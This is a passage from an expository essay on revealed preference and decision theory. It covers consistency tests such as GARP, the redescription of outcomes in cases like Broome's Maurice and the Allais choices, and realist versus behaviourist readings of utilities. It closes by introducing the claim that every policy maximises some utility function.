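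Random buyers can make a test look more demanding than it is. People dividing money often keep all of it or split it equally, so if the budget lines cross somewhere else, random buyers will often fail the test, but it may never detect an inconsistent person. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build imaginary subjects by drawing each choice from the choices real subjects made on the same budget. This shows when a test's budget lines cross where nobody buys, though it can make people look more erratic than they are if it combines a generous subject's choice on one budget with a selfish subject's choice on another.

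Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines how hard a test is to pass with how many people pass it. If r is the share of subjects whose behaviour fits the theory, and a is the share of all possible behaviour that would fit, the theory scores r − a. A theory that permits everything has r = 1 and a = 1, so it scores 0. If we use the pass rates of Bronars's random buyers for a, the theory being tested scores 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 in the experiment on sharing money and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 in the one on gambles.

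Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to household purchases, using what their 2010 working paper describes as a large panel survey of Spanish consumers. They warn that purchases that satisfy the axioms may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that "almost anything goes", and they find that accounting for the difference can radically change how well the theory seems to perform. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, go further. Their test starts from the hypothesis that a consumer buys at random, and they accept that the consumer is approximately maximising only if the purchases give enough evidence against that hypothesis.

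### Losing content by loosening the model

One purchase never violates GARP, and universal indifference fits everything. Less extreme concessions can cost a lot of content too.

Researchers often tolerate small violations because people make mistakes and surveys contain errors. Afriat proposed measuring a violation by the share of the budget that the buyer seems to waste. The first fruit buyer spent $5 each day when $4 would have bought a basket that the buyer's other purchase had revealed to be better, so the apparent waste is a fifth of the budget. An analyst who tolerates that much waste will count this buyer as a maximiser. The choice of tolerance can greatly affect how many people count as maximisers. Andreoni and colleagues report that in Reinhard Sippel's 1997 experiment, with ten budgets and eight goods, 57% of subjects violated GARP but very few did so severely.

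Leaving a good out of the record is worse. Hal Varian proved in 1988 that if all the prices or all the quantities of even one good are missing, it is always possible to fill them in so that the purchases pass, as Crawford and De Rock explain. Suppose the shop also sold cherries at $1 a kilo on both days, and nobody recorded how many the buyer took. If the buyer took none on the first day and 2 kilos on the second, the second day's basket would have cost $6 at the first day's prices. The buyer spent only $5 on the first day, so the first purchase no longer shows a preference for that day's basket over the second day's, and the contradiction disappears. Like the smoker's unmentioned pride, the unrecorded cherries make the choices consistent, but someone could check the receipts for the cherries.

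A theorist can also give the agent several rankings and let it use different ones for different menus. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with n options in total, n − 1 rankings are enough to fit any choice function that picks one option from each menu. They take an option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu and, for each of the other n − 1 options, write a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking that puts the chosen option first fits the choice. If the agent chooses b, the menu must be missing some other option, and the ranking that puts the missing option first fits the choice, because b is the best of what remains.

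For the diner, let b be chicken. One ranking puts steak first and chicken second, and the other puts frog's legs first and chicken second. Choosing steak from the full menu fits the first ranking, and choosing chicken when frog's legs are unavailable fits the second. There are 24 choice functions for three dishes, since each of the three pairs allows two choices and the full menu allows three. Only 6 of them fit a single ranking, but these two rankings together can account for any choice function that picks steak from the full menu, and similar pairs cover the rest.

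Kalai and colleagues suggest judging such an explanation by how few rankings it needs. They prove that the proportion of choice functions needing fewer than n − 1 rankings approaches zero as the number of options, n, grows. So with a hundred options, an explanation that uses two rankings still rules out nearly every choice function, while one that uses ninety-nine rules out none.

The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a rough guide to how simple their behaviour is. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows an obvious rule, but explaining his choices takes 3 rankings when there are 8 slices and 10 when there are 1,000. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate takes more than 9,400 rankings when there are 10,000 candidates. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method is crude, and that a wish not to look greedy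 would explain the guest's choices better.

### Consistent choice and rational choice

Passing these tests is weaker evidence of good sense than it may seem. Andreoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which even very drunk subjects chose fairly consistently. Researchers have since given similar tests to language models. Kalai and colleagues note that we would hesitate to explain choices by a ranking that plainly minimised the agent's well-being, however well it fitted them.

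Mongin argues for something stronger, that optimising can itself be irrational because working out the best option has a cost. Suppose a firm's best output depends on the wage, and the firm pays programmers to find a rule that gives the best output for every possible wage. Suppose also that rules covering more distinct decisions cost more to run. Once the firm counts this cost, it should prefer a cheaper rule, because at any given wage it could make the same sales at less expense with the rule "always produce this amount", where the amount is the best one for that wage. But picking the right constant for each wage is another rule with many distinct decisions, and the firm has not yet counted the cost of running it. When it does, it should replace this rule too. Under Mongin's assumptions the process never ends, unless the best output is the same at every wage.

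Some infinite regresses are harmless, and Mongin criticises Gilbert Ryle for supposing otherwise. A regress is harmless if, from some level on, further reflection would leave the decision unchanged. The firm's regress has no such level, so applying the principle of optimisation to the firm's own way of deciding keeps overturning the decision. A defender of the principle can answer that every method of deciding faces a regress. Mongin replies that a firm could end the regress by optimising for a few levels and then sticking with the result by routine, but that it would then no longer be optimising.

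He describes his case as an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and it depends on the wage affecting costs at every level, as it does in his model. He grants that the regress would otherwise change completely in character. The argument also applies more to agents that calculate than to the buyers in Afriat's theorem, since a shopper who buys fruit out of habit can satisfy GARP without spending effort comparing rules for shopping. Mongin answers that economists who treat optimisation as only a description face the regress too, because they must say whether the agent also optimises over ways of deciding. That is a problem for economists who claim that people optimise in everything, but those who claim only that a shopper's recorded purchases fit some utility function don't need to answer the question.

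## Redescribing outcomes to restore consistency

The fruit buyer's two purchases conflict only if an apple bought on the first day is the same good as an apple bought on the second. Other tests of consistency depend on a similar judgement, because choices can contradict one another only when some option appears in more than one of them. Anyone who wants to defend a person's choices as consistent can therefore deny that the options were the same, dividing one outcome into two. This changes the description of what the person chose, rather than adding a motive for the choice as Leibniz did.

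### Maurice and the polite guest

In *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome illustrates the method with Maurice, who prefers mountaineering to staying at home, staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function on the three holidays can represent them.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives Maurice's reasons for his preferences. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, so he would rather stay at home than see Rome, and rather see Rome than climb. But he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he regards that choice as cultured.

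If we accept these reasons, "home" covers two outcomes, since staying at home after refusing the mountains is worse for Maurice than just staying at home. His ranking becomes

home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home after refusing the mountains

and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent it. All three of his preferences fit, and the cycle has gone. Philosophers call this reindividuation.

The outcomes also have to be redescribed to make the choices of Amartya Sen's dinner guest consistent. She takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because she doesn't want to take the last apple. This violates alpha, since she refuses an apple she would have taken if there had been another beside it. If "an apple" and "the last apple" are different outcomes, her choices fit a single ranking, with an apple first, taking nothing second and the last apple third.

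Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes a version in which the choices form a cycle. A guest picks one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely picks the small apple over the big one. To remove the cycle, we have to treat taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one as a different outcome from taking the big apple and leaving the host the orange.

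### Regret in the Allais choices

Outcomes can also include how someone feels about the result of a gamble. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices whose outcomes, in one common version, depend on drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
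| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Suppose someone prefers A to B and D to C, as Allais expected many people would. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D, so no utilities for the three sums of money fit both preferences.

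But a person who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million, and may regret it bitterly. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 has turned down only an 11% chance of a million. So we can count "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate outcome, with utility r. If we set the utility of plain nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, preferring D to C requires $5 million to have a utility above 1.1. Suppose it is 1.2. Preferring A to B then requires

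1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.01 × r,

so r must be below −1. With these numbers, the regret has to be worse than losing a million dollars that one already had.

Including regret in the outcome also leads to a prediction. Whatever the exact utilities, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer a certain $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, because this gamble has the same odds as B on the eleven tickets where B differs from A. They must therefore also prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. If they take the 90% gamble, including regret in the outcome hasn't made their preferences consistent. A defender could divide the outcome again, and say that losing hurts more when the chance of losing was one in a hundred than when it was ten in a hundred.

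### Splitting without limit

Broome worries that nothing limits how finely the defender can distinguish outcomes. Suppose we describe every option partly by what else was available, so that "Rome when the alternative was home" and "Rome when the alternative was mountaineering" are different outcomes. Three options taken in pairs then yield six outcomes, and each occurs in only one choice. Transitivity applies when someone prefers A to B and B to C, which requires B to appear in two choices, and now no outcome does. We can give a utility of 1 to whatever the person took and 0 to whatever they refused, and this function will fit any choices.

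After this kind of splitting, every one of the 35 trillion patterns of choice between pairs of ten options passes, and the theory scores 0 on Selten's measure of predictive success. (The same method applied to whole histories gives a utility function for any behaviour over time.)

Filipović's example of an investor called Herb shows that outcomes can be split with very little basis. Herb wants a higher return and is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates some of these shares when he sees them alongside certain others. We can split Fiat into "Fiat alongside Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat alongside Volkswagen", which he ranks last. His ranking then has the same form as Maurice's, though his reasons seem much worse.

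Broome uses this problem against a view he calls moderate Humeanism. David Hume held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but holds that a set of preferences can be irrational if they are inconsistent. Broome argues that if people may divide outcomes however they like, no set of preferences over practical options is inconsistent, so the moderate Humean has to permit any such set. To avoid this, the Humean would have to say that some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference, and so give up Humeanism.

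Piper argues in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that neither transitivity nor the other familiar axioms can exclude cyclical preferences without logical constraints that decision theory's usual notation cannot express. *What We Choose, What We Prefer* (*Synthese*) sets three conditions for an account of what rational agents choose and prefer. Two of them bear on splitting, namely that axioms such as alpha and beta should remain plausible and that agents should be able to violate them. Under a good limit on splitting, Sen's guest would therefore satisfy the axioms, but other agents could still violate them.

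### Differences that justify a preference

Broome proposes two limits on redescribing outcomes. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under his requirement of indifference, we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, but a rational person must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in that way.

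Maurice's four-place ranking puts staying home above staying home after refusing the mountains. If nothing justifies that preference, both proposals rule it out. Under the principle of individuation, the two outcomes count as one, so his preferences are cyclic again. His ranking also violates the requirement of indifference, which keeps the outcomes distinct but doesn't allow him to prefer either one.

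Filipović explains that for Broome a difference between outcomes justifies a preference if it makes one outcome better than the other. If refusing the mountains is cowardly, then staying at home after refusing is worse than staying at home without having refused, and Maurice is rational. Mamou applies the same principle and concludes that the two outcomes are identical, which would make Maurice irrational. To decide between these readings, we would have to know whether refusing to climb a mountain is cowardly and whether that matters, and the axioms of decision theory don't settle either question.

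Herb seems irrational under Broome's limit, at least if he cares only about money, because a Fiat share pays the same whatever else he could have bought. Other cases are harder to judge. Filipović, following the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Filipović doubts that we can tell whether feeling silly justifies Maurice's preference without first deciding whether the preference makes sense. He also asks why, if feeling silly does justify it, Herb's hatred of certain pairings shouldn't justify his preferences too.

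Part of this difficulty goes away if the feelings are real experiences. An evening of feeling foolish is unpleasant, and it can count as part of the outcome just as a headache can. Likewise, Herb has a reason to avoid Fiat if holding the shares after turning down Volkswagen would make him miserable for years. But if he expects no distress and simply objects to the pairing, Broome has to say that Herb may not rationally care about this, and Filipović asks why someone who does care should listen.

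Basing the limit on goodness also makes the theory harder to use. According to a review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Bermúdez accepts that a theory about which outcomes are objectively better could be used to assess people's choices. But he argues that it could not guide those choices, because people cannot use objective betterness in practical reasoning.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

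James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) defends a Humean alternative. Dreier lets Maurice divide his outcomes, but requires him to accept everything the new ranking implies. Four outcomes form six pairs, and Maurice could face a choice between the outcomes in only three of them.

| Comparison | Maurice must prefer | Could he face this choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Yes |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Yes |
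| Mountaineering or home after refusing the mountains | Mountaineering | Yes |
| Home or mountaineering | Home | No |
| Rome or home after refusing the mountains | Rome | No |
| Home or home after refusing the mountains | Home | No |

Maurice never gets to choose between mountaineering and staying at home without refusing to climb, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering is a refusal. Dreier thinks he can still have a preference between them. Maurice can imagine staying at home without any cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to climbing. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are intransitive even after staying at home is split into two outcomes. In a passage Mamou quotes, Dreier adds that Maurice is also irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but didn't care how one option was related to the other.

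So transitivity can still fail, and Dreier hasn't had to tell Maurice what to care about. But Herb can pass the test too. If we ask him to compare a Fiat offered alongside a Renault with a Volkswagen, he can sincerely say he prefers the Fiat. Filipović objects that Dreier's test is too weak, since anyone with circular preferences might also have the extra preferences it requires.

Mamou thinks the test picks out the wrong people. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she would be homesick. Nothing in this story implies that she would prefer home to the mountains if we removed the cowardice, so she fails Maurice's test although her preferences seem reasonable. Dreier could answer that we should divide Rome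 instead of home:

Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome after refusing home

Mauricette then has to prefer Rome without homesickness to home, and she probably does. Mamou considers a reply along these lines and objects that people would have to examine a great many imaginary comparisons before they could call themselves rational. If we treat each of ten options as a different outcome depending on which other option it was paired with, we get 90 outcomes and 4,005 comparisons between them, only 45 of which are choices anyone could face.

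These extra preferences make the theory hard to test, because Maurice can tell us what he would prefer in an impossible situation but we cannot offer him the choice. Economists who define preference by choice must say he has no such preference, so they cannot use Dreier's limit. For them, Maurice's three choices would fit the theory whatever he imagined.

### The properties people want

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, offers another way to decide when outcomes differ. As Mamou explains it, Pettit thinks people want things because of their properties. If John goes to the cinema and this disappoints his mother, he wants the outcome for one property and dislikes it for another. Decision theory starts from attitudes to outcomes and doesn't specify what makes two outcomes the same. Pettit argues that the answer has to come from our everyday understanding of what people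 want. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but finds Pettit's appeal to everyday psychology unsupported.

On this approach, we may treat staying home as two different outcomes for Maurice, because one version of it is cowardly and he dislikes cowardice. If Herb wants only a high return, we may not split owning a Fiat share in the same way, because the return is the same in both cases. We may split it if he also dislikes owning something he chose over a Volkswagen share. Whether we may split an outcome depends on what the person cares about, even if he has no good reason to care about it.

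Appealing to properties can still become empty if we are free to invent them. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people considered a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When told instead that 400 would die under the first programme, most preferred the gamble. Mamou points out that we can call this inconsistent only if we assume that being saved and not dying are the same outcome.

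Dietrich and List's model, in which people attend to different properties in different situations, might explain such reversals. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replies that the model would then have to distinguish properties even where nothing could have one without the other, as with being saved and not dying here. He also thinks that explaining choices that depend on the menu doesn't require the model's extra flexibility. Sen's guest, for instance, can care about not taking the last apple in every situation, even when the question doesn't arise.

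### The clash with Savage's acts

Splitting outcomes causes a further problem for Savage's theorem, which requires the agent to rank all acts, meaning all assignments of outcomes to states of the world. These include constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. Savage uses the agent's ranking of constant acts to define its preferences over outcomes.

This causes little trouble with sums of money, because we can imagine getting $10 whatever the weather. But suppose the outcomes include "nothing, after turning down a certain million" and "nothing, without having turned down a certain million". Savage's theory requires us to rank an act that gives the first outcome if ticket 1 is drawn and the second if ticket 2 is drawn. Nobody could perform this act, because whether a certain million was on offer doesn't depend on which ticket is drawn later. Maurice would likewise have to rank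 an act that leaves him at home after refusing the mountains if it rains, and at home without having refused them if it doesn't.

Filipović treats constant acts as a precedent for Dreier's imaginary preferences, since Savage already required preferences between things that people can rarely choose. The precedent is only partial, because a constant act that pays $10 is possible even if nobody offers it, while the acts Dreier needs are contradictory. If we leave out the contradictory acts, Savage's theorem no longer applies as he stated it, so a defender who splits outcomes to keep someone's preferences consistent may lose his derivation of utilities from those preferences.

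Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem, because its agents rank propositions and don't have to rank impossible acts. It also limits how coarse and fine descriptions can be related. If a proposition p can come true in several mutually exclusive ways pᵢ, its desirability is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p),

the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is if p is true. Suppose Maurice's four outcomes have desirabilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If he stays at home and is equally likely to have refused the mountains or not, staying at home has a desirability of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, between Rome and mountaineering. This rules out a cycle among the three undivided holidays. But Mamou argues that it doesn't remove the need to choose a description, because Maurice can still say that undivided "home" was never what he was offered. When he compares home with mountaineering, he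 knows that staying would mean refusing to climb.

### What the agent cares about

Filipović argues that every limit on splitting outcomes faces a dilemma. If the limit depends on what the agent cares about, it will allow splitting to remove nearly any preference cycle, because someone who ranks an outcome differently when the alternatives change usually cares about something that explains the difference. If it doesn't, it has to rule out some of the agent's concerns, which requires a theory of what is worth caring about. He suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some areas of life but not in others, in which case Maurice could be rational despite his cyclic preferences.

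Mamou answers on behalf of the Humean that decision theory starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice is inconsistent if he says that three outcomes are enough and consistent if he says that he needs four, but he cannot say both. Deciding which description is right is a task for a separate theory, so Mamou thinks Broome's demand falls outside the scope of decision theory. Filipović replies that Herb's complete description would include the pairings, and that a theory which lets Herb decide what is relevant will count him as consistent.

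It will, but a moderate Humean can accept this. The view is meant to rule out some combinations of preferences, not to condemn strange concerns. If Herb cares only about his return, his cycle is irrational by Humean standards, because he is choosing badly for his own purposes. Filipović tries to strengthen the case by having Herb believe that Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. But this is a belief about returns, and Hume allowed us to criticise a preference that rests on a false belief. Herb escapes Humean criticism only if he cares about the pairings for their own sake, and a theory on which he is still irrational would indeed need a view of what is worth caring about.

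Someone who wants only to describe or predict behaviour doesn't need such a view. Filipović notes that philosophers consider the splitting problem less significant for descriptive theories, but an observer can still make a descriptive theory empty by inventing a new concern after each choice. The observer needs other evidence that the agent has the concern. If Maurice hates to seem cowardly, he should also hesitate to refuse a dare. If Sen's guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, the guest should leave the last biscuit too. If Herb's dislike of seeing Fiat beside Volkswagen affects only the choice it was meant to explain, we have no more reason to believe in it than in the unnoticed motive that supposedly made Reid's debtor pick one shilling out of two hundred.

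## Whether utilities and probabilities are facts about the agent

A guest who leaves both the last apple and the last biscuit probably does care about politeness. A utility function would put a number on how much she cares, but that number may or may not correspond to anything in her. Expected utility theory rules out many combinations of choices, so Reid and Macaulay's complaint about motives does not apply to it. But its utilities and probabilities could still be empty in another sense, if they only restate an agent's choices in numbers.

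### Advice that nobody can use

James Dreier argues in *Rational preference* that it is misleading to think of decision theory as advising people to maximise their expected utility. If a woman's utility function is whatever the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem constructs from her preferences, then she has no such function to maximise when her preferences violate an axiom. When they satisfy all the axioms, the option she prefers always has the highest expected utility, so she has nothing to correct. Dreier concludes that the theory's real advice is to attend to the axioms.

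In the fruit example, the banana has a utility of 0.6 because the agent is indifferent between it and the 60% gamble. Given that indifference, the axioms already require the agent to prefer the banana to an even chance of an apple or a cherry, which has a utility of 0.5. Advising the agent to take the banana because of its higher utility makes the calculation easier but gives the agent no new reason.

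The advice to maximise expected utility would have more content if we could identify utility without looking at the agent's preferences. Dreier notes that someone predicting how corporations behave might interpret utility as profit. A furniture maker who would rather build beautiful chairs at a loss than ugly ones at a profit can satisfy every axiom without maximising expected profit. Similarly, if utilities were real strengths of desire, someone could have consistent preferences and still fail to maximise expected utility.

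### The same choices from different numbers

The theorems give a nearly unique utility function, and in Savage's case a unique probability function. This uniqueness may suggest that the functions measure something real, but it depends on assuming that the agent maximises expected utility, as the philosopher Lyle Zynda points out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000). Without that assumption, the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

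In his example, the agent's degree of belief is 9p + 1 wherever the standard theory would assign a probability of p. It is 1 for something impossible and 10 for something certain. Suppose a bet yields a prize of utility x if it rains and one of utility y if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is p, the bet's expected utility is

EU = px + (1 − p)y.

Zynda's agent has a degree of belief b = 9p + 1 in rain and c = 9(1 − p) + 1 in dry weather. If it subtracts 1 from each before weighting the prizes, the bet's value is

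V = (b − 1)x + (c − 1)y = 9px + 9(1 − p)y = 9 × EU.

V is always nine times EU, so both agents rank all such bets in the same order. But when p is 0.6, b is 6.4 and c is 4.6, which add up to 11, while the agent's degree of belief that it will either rain or stay dry is only 10. On any scale, the probabilities of rain and dry weather must add up to the probability that one or the other happens, so b and c are not probabilities.

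Changing the rule also changes the utilities. An agent could assign the apple, banana and cherry the numbers 10, 3.98 and 1, and value a gamble by raising each prize's number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. It would value the 60% gamble at 10^0.6 × 1^0.4, or 3.98, the same as the banana, and the even gamble at 10^0.5, or 3.16, so it would still prefer the banana to the even gamble. It would make the same choices as the agent with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0. But the banana now lies a third of the way from the cherry to the apple, rather than 60% of the way.

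The von Neumann–Morgenstern uniqueness clause therefore fixes an agent's utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit, only once we have decided to average utilities by probability. It doesn't rule out that the agent combines other numbers by another rule.

### Probabilities and tastes that vary with the weather

Savage's uniqueness clause also assumes that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. If we drop this assumption, choices don't determine the probabilities even for an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose someone's bets on the weather fit a 60% probability of rain. They fit a 20% probability equally well if prizes are worth three times as much to this person on wet days and half as much on dry ones, because

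0.6x + 0.4y = 0.2 × 3x + 0.8 × 0.5y.

If we replace each state's probability p with any positive q, provided that the new probabilities add up to 1, and multiply all the utilities in that state by p/q, every expected utility stays the same. So we cannot tell from a person's bets whether they expect rain or just enjoy prizes more when it is raining.

Such state-dependent utilities are common. Many people, for example, would value the same $100 more if they were ill than if they were well. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent these people. We could count "$100 while ill" and "$100 while well" as different prizes, but Savage's theorem would then again require the agent to rank contradictory acts.

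### Holmes after the blow

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what people's beliefs and desires are. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how to do it, yet he still prefers to keep her safe and acts on that preference. The theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he wants. They add that a cash machine can also be represented as a tireless human bank teller, which it is not.

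Someone might object that Holmes's condition is impossible, because a desire that never influences what a person prefers is not a desire. Meacham and Weisberg correctly reply that this assumption about minds does not follow from the theorem. The assumption is plausible for a mismatch as extreme as Holmes's, but much less plausible if it means that preferences fix the exact strength of every belief and desire.

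Meacham and Weisberg then ask whether the link between the theorem's numbers and people's minds is an empirical claim or a definition. As an empirical claim, it conflicts with how people behave. Many would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We can explain this by supposing that they value large percentage discounts, but if we treat every habit and bias this way, utility becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain. Meacham and Weisberg also cite experiments in which people violate independence and transitivity. Researchers have since disputed some of the evidence about independence, but a realist who relies on the theorem still has to show that people come close enough to satisfying its axioms.

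A defender can weaken the claim to say that expected utility theory only approximates people's minds. Meacham and Weisberg answer that rivals such as cumulative prospect theory, which lets people weight probabilities unevenly, predict choices better at the same level of abstraction, though they acknowledge that some researchers disagree. A defender can also say that the utilities would be real if people satisfied the axioms. But we have no evidence about the minds of such people, who might reach their consistent preferences by Zynda's rule or another one.

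If the link between preferences and utilities is a definition, people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and everyone else maximises expected utility automatically. Dreier reaches the same conclusion and is content to recommend the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg treat it as an objection to anyone who hoped to derive a duty beyond obeying the axioms from the theorem. In another of their examples, Jones expects more utility from drinking a glass of fine whisky than from anything else he could do, but pours it down the sink. If his preferences match those of some puritan who maximises expected utility, he has broken no axiom, even though he has failed to pursue what he wants most.

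### What realists and behaviourists count as evidence

Zynda himself responds by treating as real only what all the representations share. On this view, his agent's 6.4 and the standard 0.6 are two ways of writing one state of mind. Both scales preserve the comparison "rain is more likely than dry weather". They also preserve rules such as the rule that if A is more likely than B, and C is incompatible with both, then "A or C" is more likely than "B or C".

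Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. They consider the function 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns a 50% chance into 0, a 90% chance into 8 and a 99% chance into 98. It ranks events in the same order as probability does, so with a suitable decision rule it can fit the same choices. If it is just another notation, there is no fact about whether someone thinks rain is much more likely than snow or only slightly more likely. But such facts seem to explain how people behave. Almost everyone would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one.

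Besides the choice itself, a realist can use hesitation as evidence, along with what people say, what frightens them and how they react to news. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. Their choice alone might suggest that they think it is dangerous, but their answers to questions would show otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the theorems allow such mismatches, but suggests that beliefs and desires matching the expected utility representation are the best explanation of an agent's preferences. This argument works well against 9p + 1, which seems to add a pointless step. It works less well against the bettor who enjoys prizes more in the rain, because that is an ordinary taste and we would need to ask about it.

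Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a realist view of this kind in economics. According to Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), they consider preferences, utilities and probabilities mental states because of the roles they play in explaining action, where utilities act as desires and probabilities as beliefs. On such a view, choices can be the main evidence for utilities and still be distinct from them, just as a track in a detector can be evidence for a particle.

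Thoma defends the behavioural interpretation, on which preferring A to B means that the agent chooses A over B, or would if offered both. Her reason is that one theory can then cover all consistent choices without explaining what causes them. People choose from habit, impulse, duty and calculation, and economists have also applied the theory successfully to rats and pigeons. Her argument doesn't rely on the old doctrine that science should ignore the mind.

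Thoma also doubts that the mental states that realists appeal to would explain much. We say that a man drank from a mug because he wanted coffee, but decision theory needs him to have preferences about far more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when he isn't running late and there is enough left for his flatmate. He is unlikely to have had a separate attitude to each of these, especially if he drank without thinking. His choices across many mornings may still reveal that he cares about coffee, punctuality and his flatmate, and Thoma thinks these broader attitudes explain his behaviour. A realist could reply that he would form the detailed preferences if asked, but preferences he hadn't yet formed can't have made him drink.

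Thoma's behaviourism makes one concession, which is that economists must take account of agents' beliefs when they describe their options (Thoma 2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*). Romeo's options, for example, must be the ones he thinks he has, which don't include eloping. A behaviourist therefore needs some evidence about what Romeo believes, but none about how strongly he desires anything.

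The choice between these interpretations also affects what decision theory can recommend. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they ought to choose. The agent that multiplies gives one reason to agree. Suppose 10, 3.98 and 1 are its real strengths of desire for the apple, banana and cherry. An even gamble between the apple and the cherry then offers an average desire of 5.5, but the agent takes the banana. It satisfies every axiom, so we need some other argument for maximising the average if we want to call this a mistake. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* attempts one that takes probabilities and utilities as given and starts from the principle that one should prefer an option to any other it dominates.

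The behaviouristic reading has its own weakness as a source of advice. A review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* reports the argument that if utility only measures choice, the theory requires people to make their preferences consistent but cannot restrict what they choose in new situations. This is right about people who have no relevant preferences yet or are willing to revise the ones they have, but too strong when existing preferences settle the new choice, as they did for the banana and the even gamble.

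### Looking inside the agent

Engineers can look inside a program for utilities, which nobody can do with Holmes. Suppose three programs always make the same choices between bets on the weather. Program A stores 0.6 as the probability of rain and a utility for each prize, and picks the bet with the highest expected utility. Program B works the same way, but it stores 0.2 as the probability of rain, triples A's utilities for wet days and halves them for dry days. Program C stores only a table of which bet to take from each pair.

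A behaviourist can describe all three as maximising expected utility with a 60% probability of rain, without looking inside them. A realist will say this is true only of program A. To check, the engineers can change the stored 0.6 to 0.3 and see whether the program bets as if rain had become less likely. If the program also uses that number to print a weather forecast, the forecast should change too. A trained neural network has no labels on its internal numbers, so a realist would first have to find a quantity that affects the network's behaviour in this way, and there may not be one.

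McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop the behaviourist position mathematically. In their framework, an observer can explain a robot's behaviour both by its internal mechanism and by a goal and a set of beliefs for which that behaviour would be optimal. Usually several combinations of goal and beliefs fit. The robot in their model acts to maximise the chance of succeeding at least once, without necessarily knowing whether it already has. An observer can treat it as learning from its sensors while always assuming that it has not yet succeeded, even when it has. The observer can also explain the same behaviour by beliefs that change only in response to the robot's actions and sensor readings. McGregor and colleagues regard this variety as a strength of their approach. A realist would want to know which of these beliefs, if either, the robot's memory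 contains.

A behaviourist may still have a practical reason to read the code. On Thoma's definition, preferences include choices the agent would make if offered them, and nobody can test every bet. Programs A and B can calculate the value of a new bet. If a bet is missing from program C's table, the program can't give an answer, even if its past choices fit a utility function that implies one.

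## A utility function for every policy

Program C's table gives a bet to take from each pair it covers. A policy is a complete table of this kind, which gives an agent's action for every possible history of observations and actions. For any policy, we can write down a utility function that it maximises. This is the old charge that utility representations are empty, applied to machines. It matters because people have argued that advanced AI will maximise utility and will therefore be dangerous.

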